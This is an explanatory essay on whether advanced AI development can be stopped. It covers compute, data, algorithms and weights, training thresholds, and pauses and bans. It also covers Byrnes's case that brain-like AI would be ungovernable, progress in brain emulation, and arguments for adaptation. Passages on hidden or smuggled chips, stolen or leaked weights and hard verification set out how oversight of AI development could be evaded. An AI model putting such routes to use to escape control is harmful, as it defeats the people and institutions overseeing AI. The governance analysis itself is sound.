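# Can AI development be stopped? The spread of algorithmic knowledge and the case for adapting to its consequences

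## What goes into an advanced AI system, and what stopping its development could mean

Whether anyone can stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence is a question in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions societies use to steer the technology. "Advanced AI" includes today's most capable systems and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people think that once scientists understand how intelligence works, nobody can keep others from building it, so effort should go into handling the consequences. Others want governments to ban it, pause it, or slow it jointly with their rivals. Much of the disagreement is practical and depends on what a developer needs to build such a system, how easily those things spread, and what a government would be stopping.

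### The ingredients

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Their behavior depends on their weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data (the examples), algorithms (the methods for learning from them) and compute (the processing power used to train or run the system). Skilled people combine these to produce the weights.

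Algorithms are ideas, set down in papers and code. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows how much one idea can matter, because its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. They published it in 2017 in a paper that anyone can read. Sastry and colleagues point out that once a reader has downloaded a paper, copies can spread at almost no cost even if the original website deletes it. Nobody can take the idea back from the people who have read it, or even count them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

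Companies guard the methods they don't publish. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A method stays secret until someone leaks it, steals it or works it out independently.

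Compute comes from physical chips. Each chip sits in one place, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The supply chain is narrow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. An authority can therefore trace chips from the factory to the building that houses them, though not always. Operators could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and smuggled chips leave few records. Finding the building also does not reveal what the chips are computing.

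Training data can be copied like any other file, but developers mostly keep theirs private. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

Weights can be copied just as easily, and they contain the result of the whole development effort. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to advanced AI development, but the file size is not disputed. A developer can keep its weights private, as the leading companies do. If a thief copies them, the developer still has the original and may not notice the theft.

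Skilled researchers cannot be copied, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and pass on in person, and which documents never fully capture. Barnett judges that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers move between firms and countries, and free societies limit surveillance of them.

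Sastry and colleagues graded each ingredient on how well outsiders can detect it, how well its holder can exclude others from it, and how well anyone can measure it. The grades are their judgements, not measurements.

| Ingredient | Detect | Exclude others | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low |
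| Trained weights | Low | Medium | Low |

The "medium" rating for measuring algorithms needs qualification. Researchers can estimate how much compute a new method saves, but they can't tell from that estimate who is using the method.

### Training, inference and the counting of compute

Training produces a model and inference runs it. In training, a computer might feed the network the words "The capital of France is", compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers. During inference, the weights stay fixed while the network computes a reply to a user's question.

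Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run the model afterwards. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, and some models now give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, so inference can also take a lot of computing power.

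Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It required US companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at the reporting threshold would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold.

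Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute required for a given ability. Suppose a model needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to pass a certain exam, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, which is at the slow end of the estimates that Barnett collects. A year later a developer needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same result, and the year after that 10²⁵, on the same chips. Algorithmic knowledge is the hardest ingredient to trace, and it affects the usefulness of the easiest one to trace, chips. A published idea can make every chip in the world more useful to its owner, including chips that no inspector has found.

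Abilities also spread through open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. If it had withdrawn them the next day, everyone who had already downloaded them would still have had a working copy. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. For example, a company might give a rival's model a hundred thousand mathematics problems and train its own model on the worked solutions. It doesn't need the rival's weights to do this, and access as an ordinary customer may be enough.

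### What "stopping" can mean

In the strictest sense, stopping AI development means a permanent ban, under which a law or treaty forbids anyone to build a certain kind of system. A pause halts some kinds of development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. For example, it could forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, or until developers can pass an agreed safety test. A slowdown lets work continue, but with less compute or longer testing between models. Some developers now ask for this themselves. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, even as the company described its progress towards AI that builds better AI.

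A limit on release allows a developer to train a model but not to make it available to everyone. One version is structured access, in which the developer lets only a restricted set of users work with the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists it alongside restrictions on publishing weights. Under a limit on use, people have the model but are forbidden to do certain things with it, such as design a pathogen.

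These measures apply at different stages. Bans, pauses and slowdowns mostly act on training, which at the frontier happens in a small number of very large facilities. Limits on release act on the weights, and limits on use act on inference, which can happen anywhere someone has a few good chips. In most industries, regulators concentrate on the sale and use of products. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but doubt they would be adequate against the most severe risks, because no regulator could reliably find every running copy of a model. However, limits on use let people benefit from models that a ban on training would have prevented.

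The effect of a measure depends on when it is imposed and by whom. A ban on training comes too late for a model that a developer has already trained. Ordering the developer to delete the model doesn't solve this, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. One company can stop its own work, and one government can stop the companies within its borders, while development continues elsewhere. A halt that states expect each other to keep requires verification, so that each can check whether the others are complying. A joint slowdown requires it too, because in Barnett's view slowing or steering AI takes largely the same mechanisms as halting it.

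### Three claims about whether anyone can stop it

"You can't stop AI" may mean that no policy, however strict or widely adopted by states, would keep somebody from eventually building it. It may mean, more narrowly, that people can only delay AI, because feasible restrictions would work for a while and then fail. Or it may mean that people can prevent some forms of AI but not others.

Evidence that a restriction only delayed AI does not show that nobody could ever prevent it. In a hypothetical case, a group of states forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, at a time when a certain dangerous system would take 10²⁷. The states enforce the rule perfectly, but methods improve and the compute that the system requires falls to a third each year. After a little over two years, a developer trains it legally, under the limit. The rule only delayed the system, but the states could also have lowered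 the limit as methods improved, or restricted the research that was improving them. Those measures might have failed too, or required more than anyone would accept, but the history of a fixed limit does not provide the evidence needed to tell. Similarly, two years of success under the limit would not have shown that it could hold for fifty.

The two claims also leave different questions open. Someone who thinks development can only be delayed still has to ask how long the delay would last and what people could do in that time.

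Evidence about whether people can prevent one form of AI does not automatically carry over to others, because their requirements differ. The 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The cluster that needs eleven and a half days for 10²⁶ operations would complete 10²³ in under seventeen minutes, so a government able to find every giant training run might well miss runs of the smaller size. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but one appeared to have crossed the biological one. A whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, would need yet another set of ingredients, starting with a very fine map of that brain.

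### Where AI stands in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most capable publicly available model as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the leading company, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These gaps are between public models, and companies may have reached the same levels earlier with unreleased models.

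AI already does a substantial part of the work of building AI. In September Anthropic began to publish figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. To get these figures, Anthropic listed some 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models judged how far AI had carried out each kind.

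Kahn reported that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that a human researcher does. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks related to inference.

All this seems to be making AI improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If the trend continues, research skill, which used to exist only in people, will increasingly be stored in model weights that anyone with the file can copy, blurring the line between two of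 the ingredients. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that, for now, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

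## The argument that understanding the brain would make AI unstoppable

One argument that nobody can stop advanced AI starts from the human brain:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces intelligence.
2. Scientists can find the principles by which it does so.
3. Once someone has found those principles, people can write them down and copy them.
4. A program that used them would run on hardware that is already common.
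5. So no authority could prevent people from building and running such programs.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because an authority might act before anyone finds the principles, while there is still nothing to copy. Anyone making the argument must also claim that nobody could stop the research, and that claim is harder to defend than most of the numbered steps.

### From brain-sized computers to copied brains

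The oldest part of the argument concerns hardware. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, and forecast when ordinary computers would match it. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also forecast machines as powerful as the brain by about 2020, and human-level AI about a decade later.

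Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, raises the obvious objection that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing clever without the right software. Both forecasters knew this. Moravec thought that software would follow, because "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the problem and hoped to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain.

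Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, offered a way round it. Their roadmap, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford, describes how one might scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a software model and run the model on a computer. They thought this would take little understanding of the brain as a whole. Engineers would need a database of the parts and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, and intelligence would emerge from the parts as it does in a skull. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described the result as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". (The economist Robin Hanson later devoted a book, *The Age of Em*, to the society that such copies might form.)

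One of the roadmap's stated assumptions is scale separation, the idea that below some level the details stop mattering. A programmer can predict what a computer will do by following its bits, without tracking electrons, and perhaps a model of neurons and their connections could likewise ignore individual molecules. If the brain has no such level, emulation may be infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that engineers would need some understanding of brain function, if only to know which data to collect.

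They noticed a difference between computing and brain scanning that matters for control. Computers get faster because millions of people buy them, whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Large-scale brain scanning has few researchers and no mass market, so its progress depends on whether people choose to fund it.

### Copying a brain and learning its rules

An emulation of a person's brain would start with that person's memories, skills and fears. A brain-like AI would use the brain's learning principles without copying anybody, so it would start out knowing almost nothing, like a newborn. Emulation requires a preserved brain and a great deal of scanning equipment, but only modest theory. Brain-like AI might need very little equipment, but it requires a theory of those principles, which nobody has.

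They also differ in how much computation they need. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, explains why using the example of a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. He thinks simulating neurons would be similarly wasteful, and that a programmer who understood the brain's learning rules could implement them directly with perhaps a hundredth of the computation. He admits he gives no justification for that figure.

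His other example is a programmer's attempt in 2011 to emulate the Super Nintendo games console exactly. The programmer struggled to run the emulator at full speed on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's, although rougher emulators had played the same games on much slower PCs in the 1990s. The computation a copy needs depends heavily on which details have to be right, and nobody knows which details those are for the brain.

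### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has given the most fully developed recent version of the argument. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which contains about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar design. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience.

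Even if that description is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information for the entire body. Evolution changed rather little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered.

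He does not think that large language models such as Claude have it. He thinks they compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering, and that they will never become superintelligent. A person can start a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without help from a more intelligent being, and he expects that language models will never do this.

The new kind of AI would take little compute to train. Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming card would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. It might take many months on a single card, but he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

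He also thinks that once the new approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. One reason is that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so anyone who understood the outline could look up the rest.

If all this is right, the groups able to train a superintelligence would "probably number in the tens of thousands", across many countries. Byrnes thinks that even if governments knew the location of every giant data centre and the code running in it, this would help only marginally.

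He is just as pessimistic about stopping the discovery. The work that worries him is done by people who play with toy models (systems too small to be useful) and post papers and code online. He writes that regulating this work is "a hell of an ask". Governments ban the publication of nuclear secrets, but he can't imagine one treating papers on toy models the same way. He suspects that campaigns against AI help this research, because they focus on language models, which lets people trying to replace those models present themselves as allies.

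Byrnes would like the discovery to come later, and he hopes the people looking for it keep failing. He thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible if one group is far ahead, keeps its methods secret and uses its lead for testing, though he expects the delay to last months, not years. He recommends working out now how to give such an AI acceptable goals, rather than sitting back and adapting. He thinks it will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody really knows.

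### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Whether one gaming card could be enough depends on how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods of estimating this. The one he trusts most counts signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal every one to ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to do the work of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

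Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He stresses that the science is far from settled. Byrnes takes values near the bottom of each range and arrives at 10¹⁴ as a conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming card on sale when Byrnes wrote, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³, and about 130,000 people and firms had bought one by then.

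These figures are for running a brain's worth of computation. One way to estimate the computation needed for training is to count what a brain does while it grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. A card that does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is ten times slower, so it would need 200 years. A thousand cards would need about ten weeks, if every card were busy all the time and the work divided perfectly among them.

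The answer changes enormously across the plausible range:

| Computation needed to match the brain (FLOP per second) | Twenty years of learning (FLOP) | One card at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | A thousand cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10 weeks | 2 hours |
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 2 years | 18 hours |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 20 years | 1 week |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 200 years | 10 weeks |
| 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 years | 2 years |
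| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 years | 20 years |

The top row, which lies below Carlsmith's range, is Byrnes's 10¹⁴ divided by a hundred, his adjustment for implementing the learning rules directly. A single card finishes in months only in that row, so the claim about one gaming card depends largely on a factor that he doesn't justify. The claim about tens of thousands of capable groups is better supported. At Carlsmith's middle value, a thousand cards would finish the job in ten weeks, and a thousand RTX 4090s would have cost about $1.6 million at the launch price, which many companies and universities could afford.

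A card that matched the brain's speed would still take twenty years to learn what a person learns growing up. Faster hardware could shorten that time, as could dividing the learning among many machines. Some learning is easy to divide, so a thousand copies could each explore a different city for a week and pool what they found. Other learning has to happen in order. A thousand copies starting from scratch could not learn algebra by each spending a week with a textbook, because algebra builds on earlier learning. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of a hundred times or more from faster hardware, parallel experience and cutting out the inefficiencies of human childhood. It is hard to say whether he is right until somebody has the algorithm.

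The table also leaves out the many failed runs that researchers would presumably need before a successful one. It omits evolution too, which shaped the newborn brain over millions of generations. Byrnes thinks a small team could use trial and error to reproduce what evolution contributed, again because the genome is so small.

The lifetime figure also assumes that the machine learns from experience as efficiently as a person, which AI systems have generally not done. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. The figure therefore applies only to a developer who has discovered how the brain learns from so little experience.

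Memory may be as much of a limit as speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. He still thought it 75 per cent likely that one gaming PC is enough to run a human-level AI. He also reports that the writer Jacob Cannell disagrees with him and estimates that training would take about a thousand cards, because of memory rather than speed.

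The column for twenty years of learning may matter most for regulation. Every figure in it is below 10²⁶, the compute threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Advocates of a ban have drafted a treaty with a lower threshold, but any limit on the size of training runs that covered the top rows would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing. If matching the brain did require Carlsmith's unlikely 10²¹ FLOP per second, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and such a limit would easily cover it.

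### What researchers can map and simulate

Neuroscientists have made real progress in mapping how neurons connect. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every connection between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

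*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes progress in mapping brains. Researchers have complete maps of a female fruit fly's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord, which together contain about 166,000 neurons. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Researchers have also imaged a similar volume of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole. By the time of the report, they had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

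The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain at that price would cost $7 billion. This agrees with the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for proofreading. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

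Those sums could fall, because nearly all of the money goes on proofreading, which AI is getting good at. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about the cost of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would drop from billions to hundreds of millions.

A wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers record living brains to find out, but no one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. The most neurons recorded at once in a mouse is about a million, or one in seventy. Light scatters in deeper tissue, so Zanichelli and colleagues do not foresee a complete recording of a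 mammal's brain. Modellers would have to infer what the neurons do from their structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made public in March 2026. Its program connects 139,255 simulated neurons according to a real fly's wiring and links them to a simulated body. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total, which slowly leaks away, passes a limit. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. It can't form memories because nothing in the model changes with experience, whereas a living male fly remembers being rejected by a female.

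Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well but invent a childhood memory when asked for one. The virtual fly falls between the two. It has the real wiring, but models of this kind largely leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) and lasting changes in the connections. According to the same researchers, nobody had yet simulated a complete fly brain whose neurons showed even normal background activity.

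A model can match an animal's recorded activity without working the way the animal's brain does, because different settings of the model can produce the same activity. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in the rat cortex and reproduced several laboratory results, but it had no complete wiring map and inferred most connections from which cells lay close together. Even for the nematode worm, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped forty years ago, the best models reproduce only particular behaviours.

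How soon researchers expect to emulate a brain depends on its size. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that they could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, considers emulation of the human brain "a matter of when, not if", and says that it is probably a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Questions remain about whether the plan is feasible or would be useful. Even if it succeeds, a model that predicts brain data is not necessarily an emulation.

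### Will anyone find the principles?

Few people in this debate deny that the brain is physical and produces intelligence. Its existence shows that some arrangement of matter can learn as well as a person does on about 20 watts, but that arrangement may be too complex for people to work out, and even if it isn't, they may not do so this century.

Byrnes says of the cortex, "Nobody knows how it works." There are dozens of competing theories about what its layers do, and the simulations that support them are toy simulations. He treats this as a sign that something important is waiting to be found, but we would also expect it if the principles were hopelessly complicated. The genome's small size makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a short program can produce behaviour that takes a very long time to understand.

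Byrnes argued that a simple idea could escape thousands of well-paid researchers, and compared it with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof for over 160 years despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. This supports his case in one way, because a problem that looked permanently stuck was solved. But he also expected language models to remain useful research tools, like a search engine, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If such systems can lead research, they may well find the brain's learning rules themselves. The discovery could then come sooner than he thinks, and inside companies whose data centres governments already know about.

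Where the discovery first appears matters a good deal for control. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions of a brain-like method would be inefficient and would work first on very large clusters, probably mixed with language models. The commenter expects that somebody with far more hardware would use a cruder version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that making today's language models good took years of work, even though one could explain their core in about 30 pages.

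If the commenter is right, governments would get a warning and a period in which controls on large clusters still worked. Byrnes had answered a similar point in his 2023 essay, writing that most experiments happen on small machines, so a university group or a start-up might well find the method first and push it to human level with whatever computing power it had. Neither side has much evidence. The history of language models supports the commenter's view, but Byrnes's central claim is that the next method will be unlike them.

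### Copying, hardware and the points of control

The claim that a working method will spread is easy to believe, and the fruit fly provides a small example. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how programmers took the map of the fly's brain wiring and within weeks had versions of it running in video games, trading bots and web browsers. A large scientific collaboration had spent years making the map, but the programmers needed only an internet connection to copy it.

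A human emulation would need much more hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and one or two terabytes of memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so a crude proportional estimate is about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and at least a petabyte of memory. The Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's largest chips, holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would fill at least four thousand of them. Better compression might reduce that number considerably. For now, though, the premise about common hardware is false for emulation, which would have to run in a data centre of the kind that inspectors can find.

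An authority could also intervene earlier, at the scanning stage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take at least 120,000 microscopes, too many to assemble in secret. Even a mouse project would probably need one large central facility, and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A government that wanted to prevent human emulation could start by refusing to fund it.

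Brain-scanning equipment may not stay scarce. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on Davi Bock's laboratory, which took 21 million images for the fly connectome and now wants to spread its imaging technique across biology. Other groups chemically swell brain tissue so that light microscopes can resolve fine detail. One such microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000 and can image a whole mouse brain in a day, though too coarsely to trace every connection. Any control on scanning would also have to be in place before the first good scan of a human brain, because the scan would be a file that could be copied.

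Brain-like AI has no such bottleneck. Building it would not require a special microscope or, if Byrnes or Carlsmith is even roughly right about how much computation it needs, a cluster large enough to draw attention. In his 2023 essay, Byrnes concludes that AI of this kind would be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resorted to something like totalitarian surveillance. He adds that expensive training would change little, because someone would eventually leak the trained weights and others could adapt them cheaply. The argument about leaks applies to any powerful model, whether or not it is brain-like.

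An authority could still try to restrict the research. It would have to monitor scattered academics in every country with a decent university, and their work looks harmless until it succeeds. Byrnes is probably right that no government will attempt this on present evidence. But his reasons are mostly political and concern what governments are willing to do today about papers on toy models. A government that came to fear those papers might be willing to do more.

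### Why today's AI may make the brain beside the point

The leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from neuroscience. Artificial neural networks were originally loosely inspired by real neurons, but developers have since improved them mainly by making them larger, giving them more data and compute, and finding better ways to train them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) warns that, despite the shared vocabulary, modern AI is fundamentally different from a model of a brain.

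People who expect language models to lead to superintelligence therefore don't need the premise about finding the brain's principles. They think developers already have a method that works, and much of it is in published papers. But without the brain premise, it is harder to argue that the method will run on common hardware. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nobody yet knows a method that would work without them. Anyone who says today that AI is unstoppable has to argue either that somebody will discover such a method or that the current one will become cheap enough to spread.

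People who want to limit large training runs can reasonably ignore the brain for the next few years. The systems they worry about now are trained in giant data centres, and a rule about those data centres would cover them however the brain works. Ignoring the brain is less safe as a permanent plan, because it is the best available evidence of how little computation learning might require. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At Carlsmith's middle value, a person's brain uses about a thirtieth of that in its first twenty years.

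## The argument for adapting to the consequences

Many people who think that nobody can stop advanced AI recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability without preventing the capability itself. Ray Kurzweil, whose hardware forecasts supported the case from the brain, made an early version of the argument for adaptation before today's AI existed, in a dispute about self-replicating machines.

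### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up research

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an article in Wired magazine about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of machines on the scale of molecules. He feared that their products would be able to copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could keep spreading. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but Joy thought these technologies might one day let anyone with the right knowledge cause mass destruction. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous. His main precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so.

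Joy had also considered defence. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested a shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy answered that the shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect, and that nobody could build an adequate one in time.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real; he had helped alert Joy to them. But he thought nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, pursued through many separate projects, so there was no central programme to cancel. He expected a ban on the whole field to drive research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. A ban would also deprive sick people of future treatments. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he added that stopping these technologies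 was not feasible without "a totalitarian system".

Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much to give up, but he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that replicate in the natural environment, or they could make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure server.

For everything else, Kurzweil relied on defensive technology, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that it could work. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers learned to contain them. He estimated the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers, though he showed no calculation. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. That is plausible, but the response could still come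 too late. Programmers also learned from thousands of small failures, and people might not get as many chances to learn how to contain a lethal replicator.

### Hanson's forecast of a world with emulations

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is an example of studying consequences in detail. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to emulate human brains, and uses standard economics to work out what would follow if nobody did much to change the outcome. He thinks people need such a baseline before they can sensibly choose what to change.

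Much of Hanson's forecast follows from emulations being cheap to copy. Once one emulation can do an accountant's job, employers can run a million copies of it, and competition pushes the wage down towards the cost of running one. If that cost is a dollar an hour, a human accountant who needs $20 an hour to live on can't compete, however skilled. Hanson expects nearly all humans to lose their jobs, but he also expects the economy to double every month or so, which would make anyone who owned part of it rich. A holding of $1,000 that kept pace with monthly doubling would be worth about $4 million after a year.

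A government that believed this could give every citizen shares or insurance against job loss. It would have to act before the era began, because Hanson expects the era to last only one or two calendar years. The plan also depends on emulations respecting human property. Hanson thinks they would, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own savings, but if he is wrong, the shares would be worthless.

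### From a capability to its harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread, and ask what else society could change to reduce the harm. They compare this with climate policy, where countries can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

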